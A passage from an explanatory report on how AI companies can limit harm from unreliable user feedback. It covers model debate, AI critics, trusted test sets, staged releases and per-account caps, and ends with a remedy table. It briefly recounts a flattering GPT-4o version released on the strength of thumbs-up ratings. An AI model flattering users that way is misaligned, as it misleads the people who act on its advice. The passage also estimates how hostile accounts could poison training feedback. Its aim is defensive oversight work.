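Another option is to have models help a person decide. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and exposing the other's mistakes helps each one win. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People who could not see a text answered questions about it after reading a debate between models that could. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

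In a debate like this, one side is right and the debaters can quote the text. A user's request for legal advice may have no single right answer and no text to quote. If both models believe the same outdated rule, neither will challenge it. Critiques written by models can also be wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, reported in 2024 that models found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but also invented problems. People working with the critic invented fewer problems than the critic did alone.

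### Limiting the damage

A company can also accept that some feedback will be wrong and limit the harm. The simplest way is to ignore unclear reactions, as Kongsilp's third judge did by requiring 80% confidence that a user had given a clear verdict. A large service can discard most of its feedback and still have enough to learn from. But the remaining feedback comes disproportionately from blunt users, so the model may learn their preferences and neglect those of politer users.

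A trusted test set helps a company find errors that its ordinary feedback hides. The answers come from specialists or later events, and the company never trains on them. Hossain and colleagues used 100 such examples per data set to choose between a simple majority and more elaborate voting rules. The simple majority won on all eight outside data sets, so the examples mainly protected against choosing an elaborate rule that did not suit the data.

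Frequent releases make a test set less reliable, even if nobody trains on it, because the company keeps using it to choose between versions. If a model is right on 80% of 400 questions, the margin of error is about four points. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If their results vary independently, the winner will score nearly four points above average through luck alone. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, the company would test 20 versions in about four days. It therefore has to add new questions regularly or reserve some for rare, important decisions.

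Delaying a release gives problems time to appear, and releasing first to 1% of users limits how many people those problems affect. The delay is only useful if the company uses the time to look for new kinds of evidence. Waiting for more thumbs-up ratings on the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have made OpenAI more confident in its wrong decision to release it. The company could have learned more by asking test users a week later whether they regretted following the model's advice.

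Finally, a company can cap how much any one contributor affects training. If each account supplies at most c of the N reactions in a batch, k hostile accounts control at most kc/N of the batch. With a cap of 5 and a batch of 100,000, 100 hostile accounts control at most 0.5%, but 10,000 fake accounts could control half. The cap replaces the assumption that users are sincere with the assumption that each account belongs to a different person. It also reduces the influence of a conscientious user who reports 50 real bugs.

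The table shows which of the five reliability assumptions each remedy addresses. "Yes" means that training no longer needs the assumption, and "partly" means that the remedy reduces or helps reveal the harm when the assumption fails. The entries for checkable outcomes apply only to what the check measures.

| Remedy | Informed | Sincere | Free of shared bias | Unaffected by the system | Correctly read |
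|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting raters by estimated accuracy | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Learning a spread of preferences | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Written expert comments | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Users' own revisions | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Checkable outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI judge with written principles | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
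| Critique or debate | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Abstaining on unclear reactions | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Trusted test set | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Delayed release | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Cap on each contributor | No | Partly | No | No | No |
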